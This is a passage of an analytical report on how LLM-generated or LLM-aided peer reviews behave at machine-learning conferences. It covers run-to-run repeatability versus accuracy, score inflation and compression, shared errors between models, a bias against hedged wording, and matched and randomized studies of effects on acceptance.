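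Compression makes a small spread even less reassuring. If *λ* is 0.2, a full point of quality moves the score by only 0.2, so run-to-run noise of 0.3 can hide a 1.5-point difference in quality between two papers.

Nobody knows *q*, so most studies use the average human score as a stand-in. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez warn against assuming that a paper has a single objectively correct score. The human average is also noisy. Huang and Zhou estimate that at ICLR 2025, where papers had about four reviewers each, even a perfect predictor of what reviewers have in common would correlate with the average at only 0.815. When the average stands in for *q*, *m* also includes anything the model gets right and human reviewers miss.

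### A reviewer that always gives a 6

A model that gives every paper a 6 is perfectly repeatable, because rerunning it never changes the score, but the score carries no information about the paper. GPT-4o came close to this, giving almost every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7.

Mistaking stability for confidence matters when an area chair or a software tool combines the model's score with others. A standard statistical rule is to weight each measurement by one over the variance of its error, so that precise measurements count for more. This works if the variance covers the whole error. If the variance between runs is used instead, a model that always gives a 6 has zero variance and gets unlimited weight, so every paper ends up with a 6 regardless of what the human reviewers thought.

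The same mistake is also harmful in less extreme cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three human reviewers make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the area chair adds one score from the model in the numerical example above.

| How the scores are combined | Weight on the model | Typical error of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human scores only | 0% | 0.87 |
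| Plain average of all four | 25% | 0.70 |
| Weights from each reviewer's total error | 41% | 0.67 |
| Run-to-run variance for the model, total error for the humans | 89% | 0.94 |

The model is useful here, and a plain average captures most of the benefit. But an area chair who treats the model's repeatability as precision does worse than one who ignores the model.

A reviewer that gives every paper the same score, without reading any of them, can also do well on some common tests, such as average distance from human scores. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) compared six models with human reviewers on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language technology conferences that scores papers from 1 to 5. It also included a dummy reviewer that gave every paper a 2.5. The dummy was off from the human scores by 0.68 points on average, less than any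 of the six models, which were off by 0.74 to 1.10 points when averaged over five different prompts. The dummy had an unfair advantage, because the researchers set its score to the human average in advance. The models' scores also correlated somewhat with the human ones, which a constant score can't do.

Written critiques can be just as uniform. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of LLM reviewers, found that human reviewers' critiques differed strongly between accepted and rejected papers, while those of five automated systems hardly differed. Part of the human result is circular, because the human critiques helped decide which papers were accepted. A reviewer who finds equally serious faults in strong and weak papers does not help the area chair tell them apart, even though the benchmark's description of the LLM pattern, "a uniform evaluative standard across all papers", could be read as praise.

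### How much scores vary between runs

Repeatability varies a lot between models. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten ICLR 2026 papers ten times each. The models also scored lightly reworded versions of 504 papers from the same conference. The table shows the typical spread between runs and the average score for one set of reworded versions, on a scale from 1 to 10.

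| Model | Standard deviation between runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 4.7 |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3 VL give almost equally repeatable scores, but their averages for the same papers are 4.4 points apart. The typical paper falls below the acceptance threshold of 4.5 with one model and well above it with the other. At least one model's scores must be far too high or too low, and rerunning the models would not show which.

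Figures for a whole conference can also stay stable while the scores of individual papers change. In the tests by Hatzel and colleagues, the models' overall agreement with human reviewers barely changed between runs, yet 40.5% of papers got a different score in at least one of three runs. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than rerunning the same one, so tests with a fixed prompt will overstate repeatability for real reviewers, who each write their own prompts.

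Repeatability also depends partly on an LLM's "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word. Li and colleagues set it to 0 so that others could reproduce their results, which is sensible for a benchmark. This makes *e* very small but doesn't help the model understand the paper any better.

Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate the abstracts of all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions three times. A typical paper's scores had a standard deviation of just 0.23 points, but the scores were so compressed that they hardly differed between papers either. A better measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between runs. It was 0.417, so more than half of the variation was noise.

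For human reviewers, the same kind of figure, measured between different people reading the same paper, was 0.327 for one reviewer and 0.663 for the average of about four. By the usual formula for averages, the average of three GPT-4o-mini runs would reach about 0.68, so on this measure they look as reliable as a full panel of human reviewers.

GPT-4o-mini's scores are less informative than a human reviewer's. Across all the submissions, they had a rank correlation of 0.204 with the average human score, while a single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the others. The model's intraclass correlation makes its scores look better than they are, because an error that recurs on every run looks like a real difference between papers. Two human reviewers rarely make exactly the same mistake, so this inflates the human figure much less. Noise between runs lowers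 the model's correlation with the human average, but the standard correction, dividing by the square root of the intraclass correlation, raises it to at most 0.32. Even with unlimited runs, GPT-4o-mini would probably still track the human consensus less closely than one more human would.

Averaging can still help. On the smaller sample of 232 papers, which covered a wider range of quality, averaging five runs raised the model's rank correlation with human scores from 0.396 to 0.482. However, averaging did not correct the inflation.

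Later citations can be used to check both sets of scores without assuming the human ones are correct. Across 126 of these papers, human scores had a rank correlation of 0.568 with later citations, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings. Acceptance itself probably attracts citations, which would raise the correlation for human scores, but that correlation was still 0.430 among accepted papers alone. The sample is small, and citations measure attention as much as quality.

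### An error that survives every rerun

Macharla Vasu and colleagues looked for this kind of repeated error by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of their 504 papers twice, once in confident language and once in cautious language. They instructed it to leave the claims and evidence unchanged, then gave both versions to the six models.

All six tended to score the confident version higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it higher for 40% of papers and lower for 6%, with ties for the rest. For 21.0% of papers, only the confident version scored above the acceptance threshold, and for 2.8%, only the cautious one did. If noise between runs alone explained this, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. They were about equally common when the researchers changed how native the English sounded, with 7.5% of papers passing only in the more native version and 8.5% only in the less native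 one.

Claude's average scores for the two versions were 4.6 and 4.2. Averaging ten runs of each would cut the noise in a paper's score from about 0.5 points to 0.15 but would not remove this gap, so the scores would be more stable but just as biased.

The cautious versions were rather extreme, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Only two of the six models scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, so the bias is mostly a penalty for hedging. A model that otherwise does well can also have this bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 on the researchers' measure of agreement with human scores, while human reviewers reached 0.835 with each other.

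### When two reviews come from the same model

An area chair normally treats agreement between reviewers as evidence. If two people read a paper separately and both give it a 6, each score partly confirms the other. This stops being true if both reviewers copied their score from the same LLM, because both scores contain the same *m*.

In the invented example, two scores copied from the model would typically differ by only about 0.4 points, so the reviewers would seem to agree closely. But the area chair would gain almost no information from the second score, because averaging the two would reduce the error only from 1.04 points to 1.02. If the two errors were the same size but independent, averaging would reduce it to 0.74.

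This could happen fairly often. Pangram classed a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. If those reviews were scattered at random, about one in five papers with four reviews would have at least two of them. The share of papers with two scores copied from the same model must be lower, because the reviewers may have used different models or chosen their own scores.

Different models can share errors too. In the 60-paper experiment by Baumann and colleagues, AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Hatzel and colleagues report that human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only about 0.14 with each other in a sample from the same study, so by that measure an AI reviewer agreed with a human about as well as another human did.

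But this makes the agreement between AI reviewers harder to explain by paper quality. If quality were the only link between reviewers' scores, each correlation would be the product of the two reviewers' correlations with quality. Two AI reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.15²/0.14, or 0.16. The other 0.33 has to come from something that AI reviewers share and human reviewers don't. These figures are rough because they come from only 60 papers, but the gap is large.

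Some of what the models share may not be error. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini score papers in groups of five, and its scores had a correlation of 0.304 with later citations even after they controlled for the human scores. They consider this a lead to test rather than an established effect, since it comes from 126 papers at one conference.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how similar the text of the reviews was. They used a program that turns each review into a list of numbers, so that reviews with similar content and wording get similar lists, and scored how close the lists were, with 1 as the closest possible match. Pairs of human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, and pairs of AI reviews 0.882. The gap was larger when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't fully explain it.

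AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews were, with an average similarity of 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. An area chair learns little about a paper from a question that would suit any paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in even 1% of the human reviews.

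The effect was much weaker in the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Even some of that gap is expected, because the detector picks out reviews by their typical LLM wording. Similar text doesn't prove that the scores share an error, but it does make a second AI review less likely to raise something new.

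### The confidence box

Stated confidence can only guide an area chair if it is lower when the reviewer is more likely to be wrong.

GPT-4o's ratings can't have worked this way, because in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues it apparently stated a confidence of 4 out of 5 for every paper, including weak ones that it scored far too high. Human reviewers of human-written ICLR papers stated an average confidence of 3.66, with a standard deviation of 0.80. An area chair who weighted reviews by stated confidence would therefore give GPT-4o slightly more influence than a typical human on every paper.

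Most of the twelve models tested by Li and colleagues also stated more confidence than human reviewers did, usually by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Two Qwen models exceeded the human average by more than a point at one or both of the ICLR conferences studied. Some models that scored papers conservatively still stated higher confidence than humans. The average gap doesn't show whether a model is more confident about the papers it judges accurately, which an area chair would need to know.

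Reviewers who get help from an LLM don't seem to pass this confidence on. LLM-aided reviews of human-written papers had an average confidence of 3.61, slightly below the average for human reviews. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some reviewers may lower their confidence rating because they know they had help, but call this speculation.

### Do area chairs read stability as accuracy?

The studies above measured scores and reviews, but they didn't test whether area chairs trust scores more after seeing them repeated. That step is an inference, though a plausible one, because consistency in human judgment is usually a good sign that the person isn't guessing.

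Some indirect evidence supports this. Baumann and colleagues describe overreliance on AI advice as a well-documented risk, and cite work on data annotation and programming in which seeing AI output changed what people produced. They call for user studies of whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on. The work they cite concerns deference to AI in general, and a person could defer to a single score as readily as to five matching ones.

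Area chairs may also rarely see several runs of the same model. They are more likely to see repetition without recognizing it, when two reviews agree because both came from one model. A venue could give them a tool that averages several runs and displays a narrow error range. Or a reviewer could ask a model twice, get the same score both times, and write a firmer review as a result.

### Human scores are noisy too

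One argument for using LLM reviewers is that human reviewers are inconsistent. About half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS would change if the conference repeated its review, so a reviewer that gives the same answer every time might make the outcome less random. *APRES* (2026), which presents a system for revising and evaluating papers with LLMs, takes this view. In one comparison, its developers ran the same model twice on the same papers and turned the ratings into accept or reject decisions. They found LLM committees more consistent than human ones and concluded that their pipeline gives a "more reliable and less random signal of paper quality".

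The experiment supports the description "less random." It also supports "more reliable" if that only means repeatable, but the claim that the scores signal quality needs separate evidence. For example, two committees that rejected every paper would never disagree, so they would beat both the human committees and the LLMs on this test.

The reply is right if every paper gets the same model and prompt, as could happen with an official AI review, because the LLM then removes luck from the outcome. But when individual reviewers decide whether to use an LLM, which one, and how to prompt it, their choices add a new source of luck. A paper whose reviewer copies a score from Qwen3 VL has a large advantage over one whose reviewer copies it from GPT-5.5.

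Even a uniform model's repeated error has to be small compared with the human error it replaces. In the invented example, the model's total error of 1.04 points is smaller than one human reviewer's 1.5 but larger than the 0.75 for the average of four human reviewers, whose independent errors partly cancel. Adding the model to a human panel is easier to justify than replacing the panel. With three human reviewers and a plain average, adding the model improves the result as long as its errors are independent of theirs and no more than about one and a half times as large as one human's. A decent model could well meet that limit once someone has corrected its inflation and compression.

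Independence is the harder condition, and Baumann and colleagues focus their answer on it. Human reviewers differ in training and tastes, so their errors vary, while models trained on similar data tend to be wrong in the same direction. An author who draws three unsympathetic reviewers can submit the paper elsewhere and hope for better luck, but a model's fixed error will recur at every venue that uses the same model.

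Authors can also learn to exploit a stable error. In the same study, a single automated rewrite, costing about $0.25 per paper, raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points across 24 combinations of prompts and models. The researchers attribute most of this increase to style, though Hatzel and colleagues object that the prompts didn't limit the rewrites to cosmetic changes. In their own tests, Hatzel and colleagues report that repeated rounds of automated editing work in specific scenarios, raising LLM scores for 36% of the 984 papers.

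## How much does an LLM-aided review change a paper's chance of acceptance?

For a typical paper, the change is probably a few percentage points at most. The main study of the question compared similar papers at ICLR 2024 and found that those with one LLM-aided review were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often than those without one. A randomized experiment at ICML 2026 varied the rules on LLM use and found no difference in acceptance rates. Neither result is precise enough to rule out an effect of one or two points. A single paper can gain far more if a reviewer who would have recommended rejection instead copies a favourable score from a model.

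### What one score can do

Sharma and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to ICLR decisions from 2024 and 2025. It predicts the log-odds of acceptance, where the odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Leaving aside its terms for the research area and the metareview, the formula is

log-odds = constant + 3.327 × (mean score) − 0.288 × (standard deviation of the scores).

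The standard deviation measures how much the reviewers disagree. If two papers have the same average score, the one whose reviewers disagree more has slightly worse odds of acceptance.

Suppose four reviewers give a paper a 3, a 5, a 6 and a 6. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.22. If the first reviewer had copied a 6 from an LLM, the mean would be 5.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. The log-odds would be higher by

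3.327 × 0.75 + 0.288 × 0.79 = 2.72,

and since *e* to the power 2.72 is about 15, the odds of acceptance would be fifteen times as high. Nearly all of this comes from the mean, which would multiply the odds by 12 on its own.

LLM-aided reviews usually raise scores much less than that, by about 0.25 points on average. If one of four scores goes up by 0.25, the mean rises by 0.0625 and the odds of acceptance rise by 23%. The table converts both changes into chances of acceptance.

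| Chance before the change | One score 0.25 points higher | One score raised from 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 44% |
| 10% | 12% | 63% |
| 30% | 35% | 87% |
| 50% | 55% | 94% |

The same average gap in scores could come from slight generosity in every LLM-aided review or from a few scores copied from an LLM. For papers that start with a 10% chance of acceptance, an extra quarter of a point in every review raises each paper's chance by 2 percentage points. If one LLM-aided review in twelve gives a 6 instead of a 3 and the rest are no more generous than human ones, the average chance rises by 4.4 percentage points, because one paper in twelve jumps to 63% and the others stay at 10%. So the average gap in scores can understate how much help weak papers get.

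These multiples are rough. Sharma and colleagues don't mention rescaling the two predictors, so the coefficients presumably apply to ordinary score points. The 95% confidence interval they give for the first coefficient, 3.323 to 3.331, is implausibly narrow for about 19,000 papers, so it isn't good evidence that the estimate is precise.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025, provides an outside check. It looks at papers within half a standard deviation of the score at which acceptance becomes more likely than not. The acceptance rate rose steeply across this band, from roughly 12% at the bottom to 86% at the top, an increase of 3.8 in log-odds. If the standard deviation is that of individual scores, about 1.74 points in recent ICLR data, the slope is 2.2 log-odds per point. Raising the 3 to a 6 would then multiply the odds of acceptance by about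 six and a half, and the quarter-point rise would increase them by 15%. If the standard deviation is that of papers' average scores, which vary less, the slope is closer to the Cornell figure.

The regression also describes an association, so it can only illustrate what a changed score might do. Good papers tend to get high scores, persuasive reviews and a successful discussion, and the area chair sees all of these. If one score rose and nothing else changed, the chance of acceptance would probably rise less than the formula implies.

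### The matched study of ICLR 2024

Russo Latona and colleagues compared acceptance rates directly. They started with the 2,619 papers for which GPTZero flagged exactly one review. They tried to match each one with a paper that had the same number of reviews, none of them flagged, and whose scores included all of the first paper's human scores. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an LLM-aided score of 8 could be matched with one that had human scores of 6, 5 and 7.

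Many papers had several possible partners, so the researchers used software to pick the one whose abstract and reviews were closest in content. They found a partner for 98.5% of the papers, and their main analysis covers 5,132 papers, or 2,566 pairs.

ICLR accepted about 37% of papers with only human reviews and 40% of those with one LLM-aided review. The difference was 3.1 percentage points (p = 0.024), or 13.8% higher odds of acceptance. The standard error in the appendix gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 5.8 points, so the true difference could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

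They then grouped the pairs by the average of the human scores that both papers shared. Where that average was at least 5 but below 6, which they call borderline, ICLR accepted 73.6% of the papers with only human reviews. The acceptance rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for papers with an LLM-aided review (p = 0.024), and the odds of acceptance were 31% higher. The confidence interval for the difference in rates is again wide, from about half a point to 9 points. About a fifth of the matched papers were in this group.

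The study first appeared in 2024. Russo Latona and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version with the Association for Computing Machinery in October 2025. It adds an open-source detector and reports the same main figures.

### How far to trust the estimate

The 3.1 points include the effect of the LLM-aided review's own score, because the researchers matched papers on the other scores but not on this one. That is the right choice for measuring the review's total effect, but the result can't show how much of the effect comes from a generous score and how much from persuasive text. To separate the two, they would have to match papers on all the scores and see whether any difference remained.

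Higher scores alone should raise acceptance by less than the matched study estimates. At ICLR 2024, LLM-aided reviews scored papers only 0.14 points higher, which raises a paper's average by 0.035 points if one of its four reviews is LLM-aided. In *Bias at the Borderline*, 38% of papers fell within a band one standard deviation wide around the acceptance line. A shift of 0.035 points is about a fiftieth of that width, so it would carry a little under 1% of papers across the line. The matched study's estimate is about four times as large. The text of LLM-aided reviews may also help papers, but the difference between the two estimates could equally come from a flaw in the matching or from chance, since the study's confidence interval includes 1 percentage point.

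Detector errors probably don't explain the effect. GPTZero flagged 4,887 reviews, and its false-alarm rate suggests that humans wrote about 460 of them without an LLM's help. Random false alarms would only shrink the estimated effect, as would LLM-aided reviews that GPTZero missed.

False flags would be a bigger problem if they fell mostly on generous reviews. "Commendable" and "excels" are among the words most strongly linked to a flag, and a human who liked a paper could easily use either. But only about 9% of the flagged reviews are false alarms. To explain the whole 0.14-point gap, their scores would have to be 1.5 points higher than those of other human reviews. Russo Latona and colleagues also repeated the acceptance analysis with stricter definitions of an LLM-aided review and got similar effects.

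Unobserved differences between the papers are a more serious worry. Reviewers who use LLMs may be more common in certain topics, and area chairs in those topics may accept more papers. Matching papers by content should reduce this problem, but the matches were loose. Only about 20% of the pairs shared a keyword, compared with 1% of randomly chosen pairs. One of the published examples pairs a paper on reinforcement learning from recorded data with one on solving integer programming problems.

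The researchers tested how large a hidden difference between matched papers would undermine the borderline result. They measured this difference with Γ, the ratio between two matched papers' odds of getting an LLM-aided review. If the matching had worked perfectly, each paper in a pair would have been equally likely to get one, and Γ would be 1. The result stops being statistically secure once Γ passes 1.07, which means a split of 52% to 48%. A hidden factor that weak could easily exist. It would also have to be related to acceptance to undermine the result, but many characteristics of a paper are related to acceptance.

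The matching rule may also have biased the comparison. In a paper with an LLM-aided review, the score left out of the match is always the LLM-aided one, but in its partner it can be any score. For example, if a paper's human scores are 5, 6 and 6, its partner could have scores of 5, 6, 6 and 6 or of 3, 5, 6 and 6. If the researchers had left out one score at random from each candidate, the first would have matched three times in four and the second one time in four. Because they treated both as equally good matches, papers with one unusual score appear too often among the partners.

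If those unusual scores are low more often than high, the partners are weaker than they should be, and the papers with LLM-aided reviews look better than they are. The bias reverses if the scores are more often high. A placebo test could measure the bias by repeating the matching with a randomly chosen human review in place of the LLM-aided one and checking whether the acceptance rates still differed.

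The results by score group contain a puzzle as well. The acceptance rates below follow from the regression coefficients in the study's appendix.

| Average of the shared human scores | Accepted with only human reviews | Change with one LLM-aided review | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 21% | −1.4 points | 0.84 |
| 2 to 3 | 16% | +3.0 points | 0.30 |
| 3 to 4 | 16% | +4.3 points | 0.07 |
| 4 to 5 | 26% | +1.1 points | 0.61 |
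| 5 to 6 | 74% | +4.9 points | 0.02 |
| 6 to 7 | 97% | −1.5 points | 0.83 |

It is very hard to believe that ICLR accepted 21% of papers whose other reviewers gave an average score below 2. With four reviewers, such a paper would average below 4 even if the remaining reviewer gave it a 10. The groups may be mislabelled, or the tables may contain some other error. A 74% acceptance rate is also high for papers that are supposed to be near the acceptance threshold, where one would expect a rate closer to 50%.

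The table gives little support to the claim that borderline papers benefit most. The rise for papers averaging 3 to 4 was nearly as large as for borderline papers, while papers averaging 4 to 5 hardly gained. Only the borderline result has a p-value below 0.05, and with this many groups, one such result could well occur by chance. It is plausible that a generous review would matter most near the acceptance line, because the curve is steep there, but these data don't show it clearly.

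The puzzle doesn't affect the average of 3.1 points, which doesn't depend on the grouping. That average is a reasonable first estimate, but as a measure of the effect of LLM-aided scores alone, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

### How many papers, and at whose expense?

A 3.1-point rise among 2,566 papers comes to about 80 extra acceptances, with a confidence interval of about 8 to 150. The total for ICLR 2024 could be higher, because the matched study didn't cover the roughly 1,000 papers with two or more flagged reviews.

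Those 80 papers are the difference between two groups that were competing with each other. If a conference has a fixed number of places, each paper accepted because of an LLM-aided review displaces another. The papers with only human reviews therefore did worse than they would have if no reviewer had used an LLM, and their loss accounts for part of the 3.1 points.

The split is easy to work out. Let *t* be the share of papers with an LLM-aided review, *g* their gain and *l* the loss of all the others, both measured against a conference without LLM-aided reviews. With fixed places, the gains and losses cancel:

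*t·g* = (1 − *t*)·*l*.

The matched study measures the contrast *c* = *g* + *l*, and substituting for *l* gives

*g* = (1 − *t*)·*c*.

At ICLR 2024, 49.4% of papers had at least one flagged review. If the 3.1-point contrast applied to all of them and the overall acceptance rate didn't change, their chance of acceptance would have risen by about 1.6 percentage points, and that of the other papers would have fallen by about 1.5. Around 40 of the 2,566 papers with a flagged review would then have been accepted because of an LLM-aided review.

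As LLM use spreads, the loss falls on fewer papers. If 90% of papers had an LLM-aided review and the contrast stayed at 3.1 points, those papers would gain only 0.3 points each, while the remaining 10% would lose 2.8 points each.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates a conference with a fixed number of places, accepting the top 27% of papers in each research area by mean score. Real conferences such as ICLR don't strictly fix the number. If ICLR accepted every extra paper that looked good enough, no paper would lose its place and all 80 acceptances would be additional. In practice, the number of places is probably closer to fixed, because the acceptance rate hasn't risen along with LLM use.

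Either number is small compared with the ordinary randomness of peer review. If decisions at ICLR vary as much as they did at NeurIPS, a second committee would have replaced more than a thousand of the 2,260 papers that ICLR accepted in 2024 with others. A paper is therefore much more likely to lose its place because of which humans reviewed it than because a competing paper got an LLM-aided review.

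### Replacing human reviews altogether

The matched study covers reviews that a person submitted and may have scored. In an early simulation, *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o review papers from ICLR 2024 and replaced randomly chosen human reviews entirely with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o gave written comments without a score, so they trained a second model on real reviews to infer a score from the text. They then ranked the papers again and counted how many fell out of the top 30%, roughly the share that ICLR accepts.

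As more human reviews were replaced, more papers dropped out of the top 30% and lower-ranked papers took their places. Much of this happened because the inferred scores varied little, averaging 5.3 with a standard deviation of only 0.6. Suppose a strong paper has scores of 8, 8, 6 and 6 (average 7) and a weak one has 3, 3, 5 and 5 (average 4). Replacing one of the 8s and one of the 3s with a 5.3 changes the averages to about 6.3 and 4.6, which shrinks the gap from 3 points to 1.75. Smaller differences in other papers' scores can then move either paper across the 30% cutoff.

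Score inflation has less effect in a simulation like this. It leaves the ranking unchanged if every paper gets a replacement, but if only some do, those papers gain an advantage over the rest, as in the matched study.

The simulation ranks papers by average score and has no area chair who could disregard a vague review. The second model assigned the scores based on the text, and GPT-4o might have chosen different ones. A fair baseline would replace the same number of human reviews with reviews by other humans, since that would also change the ranking. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models separate accepted from rejected papers better.

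### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the matched study using later ICLR data. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (September 2026), an overview, still uses the 2024 estimate of the effect on acceptance.

After adjusting for research area, Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-aided reviews scored human-written papers 0.27 points higher than human reviews did at ICLR 2024, and still 0.26 points higher in 2025. Many more papers had this advantage in 2025 because LLM-aided reviews had become much more common.

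Repeating the analysis on ICLR 2026 data could make use of a better detector, Pangram. Baumann and colleagues searched authors' comments for complaints about AI-generated reviews and compared them with Pangram's labels. Of the 58 cases they verified by hand, Pangram had classed 50 as fully AI-generated and only 2 as fully human-written. But the OpenReview leak disrupted that year's decisions, so any effect on acceptance might not carry over to a normal year.

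Kim and colleagues' experiment at ICML 2026 is the closest thing to a replication, and its design is much stronger. From the main-track papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy on LLMs, they moved a random 10% (1,686 papers) to the conservative policy, which banned LLMs outright. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have differed only in the rules for their reviewers.

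ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a policy. Across the 940 papers that had a review from each group, the average scores differed by 0.002 points.

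The experiment tested policies that many reviewers ignored. Pangram classed 58.8% of sampled reviews as human-written for papers moved to the ban, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. The ban therefore removed AI involvement from about 22 in every 100 reviews. With 3.8 reviews per paper, that is only 0.8 fewer AI-involved reviews per paper.

The acceptance figures imply that the permissive policy changed a paper's chance of acceptance by between −2.7 and +1.7 percentage points. If the policy affected decisions only through LLM use, dividing by 0.8 gives the effect of one more AI-involved review, between about −3 and +2 points. This calculation is rough because the Pangram shares are uncertain and come from small samples. A 3.1-point effect looks too high for ICML 2026, but a 1-point effect is well within the range.

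The experiment also can't rule out score inflation as small as ICLR's. If AI-involved reviews scored papers a quarter of a point higher on ICLR's scale, a 22-percentage-point difference in their share would raise the average score by only 0.05 points. That might raise the acceptance rate by one or two percentage points, and the experiment had too few papers under the ban to reliably detect a change that small.

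The ban also mainly affected reviewers who would use an LLM if allowed but stop when told to, so the difference between the two groups comes from them. Because they follow the rules, they probably use LLMs mainly for permitted purposes, such as polishing their own text, which shouldn't change the score much. Reviewers who ignore the rules and ask a model for a verdict would do so under either policy. Both groups may have included many of them, so comparing the groups can't show how their reviews affected a paper's chances.

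## Do area chairs and editors discount weak LLM reviews?

Area chairs may give LLM-aided reviews slightly less weight than other reviews, but the evidence is indirect and any discount looks small. At ICLR, LLM-aided scores disagree with the final decision a little more often than human scores do. That would also happen if area chairs averaged all the scores. Few area chairs have time to check a review against the paper, and many say they trust long, detailed reviews, which LLMs produce easily. None of this evidence covers journal editors.

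### What an area chair can see

An area chair sees the scores, the written comments, each reviewer's stated confidence, the authors' reply and any discussion. They usually can't see how a reviewer arrived at a score. ICLR's 2026 form required reviewers to disclose LLM use, but a reviewer who used an LLM to fix some grammar and one who copied its verdict could truthfully give the same answer.

Reviewers' stated confidence doesn't help area chairs much in identifying weak LLM reviews. In the ICML 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues, 57.2% of reviewers who used an LLM said it made them more confident in their evaluations. But in the conference's randomized experiment, average confidence was 3.57 for papers under the LLM ban and 3.55 for those under the permissive policy. Area chairs may not rely much on these ratings. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), which studied ICLR submissions from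 2017 to 2025, found that reviewer confidence doesn't significantly predict whether a borderline paper is accepted.

Arous, Kennard and colleagues interviewed 27 people who had served as ICLR area chairs for *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026). Eighteen said that when reviewers disagree, they rely on long, detailed reviews with concrete evidence, written by reviewers who take part in the discussion. Five relied on the reviewers whose expertise was closest to the paper's topic, and three used the authors' replies to judge the reviews. The interviews took place in August and September 2023, when LLM-aided reviews were still new.

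LLMs can easily write long reviews. In the experiment by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, more than seven times the human average. The difference is smaller in reviews that people submit. Baumann and colleagues found that the ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated averaged 507 words, compared with 424 for the rest.

Taking part in the discussion requires more effort, so it might be a better sign. But 22 of the 27 area chairs said that reviewers often disengage after submitting their reviews, so silence is common with or without an LLM. An LLM can also help with the discussion. In the ICML survey, 15.3% of reviewers under the permissive policy used one to understand, evaluate or answer the authors' replies.

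Length can mislead people who judge reviews. Kim and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which Goldberg and colleagues lengthened reviews without adding useful information, and evaluators rated the longer versions higher.

Area chairs at ICML 2026 also rated the quality of reviews, and Kim and colleagues adjusted the ratings for how generous each area chair was. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer and rated 0.08 standard deviations higher than reviews of papers moved to the ban. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, they found no difference (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.112 to 0.097).

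Area chairs didn't rate reviews lower when they came from the group with the permissive AI policy, which used more AI. This is weak evidence about how they treat bad LLM reviews, because that policy probably led mostly to harmless polishing. Quality ratings also don't measure how much weight a review gets in the decision.

Lack of time also limits how well area chairs can check reviews. ICML had 1,728 area chairs for 24,661 papers in 2026, or about 14 papers and more than 50 reviews per area chair. Some of the area chairs Arous and colleagues interviewed spent about 10 minutes on a paper, while others spent several hours. Four human reviews of typical length total about 1,800 words and take seven or eight minutes to read. An area chair who spends 10 minutes on a paper doesn't have time to read them and also check whether a proof that a reviewer praised is correct.

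About half of those interviewed took an active role and tended to read the papers themselves. Others were reluctant to do so because they saw their job as weighing the reviewers' opinions impartially. This second group depends on human reviewers to contradict a bad LLM review, but human reviewers often miss errors too. In another experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper.

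### How often scores match decisions

Sharma and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the influence of LLM-aided reviews. In their comparison, 77.7% of human reviews and 73.8% of LLM-aided reviews matched the decision. Sorting the papers by the score of the set-aside human review shows where the gap arises.

| Score of the set-aside human review | Human reviews that match the decision | LLM-aided reviews that match | Gap |
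|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4% | 80.7% | 6.7 points |
| 3 | 80.8% | 73.5% | 7.3 points |
| 5 | 75.0% | 69.5% | 5.5 points |
| 6 | 76.0% | 74.9% | 1.1 points |
| 8 | 78.8% | 79.2% | −0.4 points |
| 10 | 79.9% | 74.6% | 5.3 points |

The gap is widest for weak papers and disappears for good ones, except in the last row, which covers very few papers. LLM-aided scores are also inflated for weak papers.

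Where the set-aside score was 5, the review favoured a paper that ICLR rejected in 91.6% of the LLM-aided mismatches. About 28 of every 100 LLM-aided reviews in this group therefore supported a rejected paper, and fewer than three opposed an accepted one. Most human mismatches in the group probably also favoured rejected papers, because ICLR rejects most papers with middling scores.

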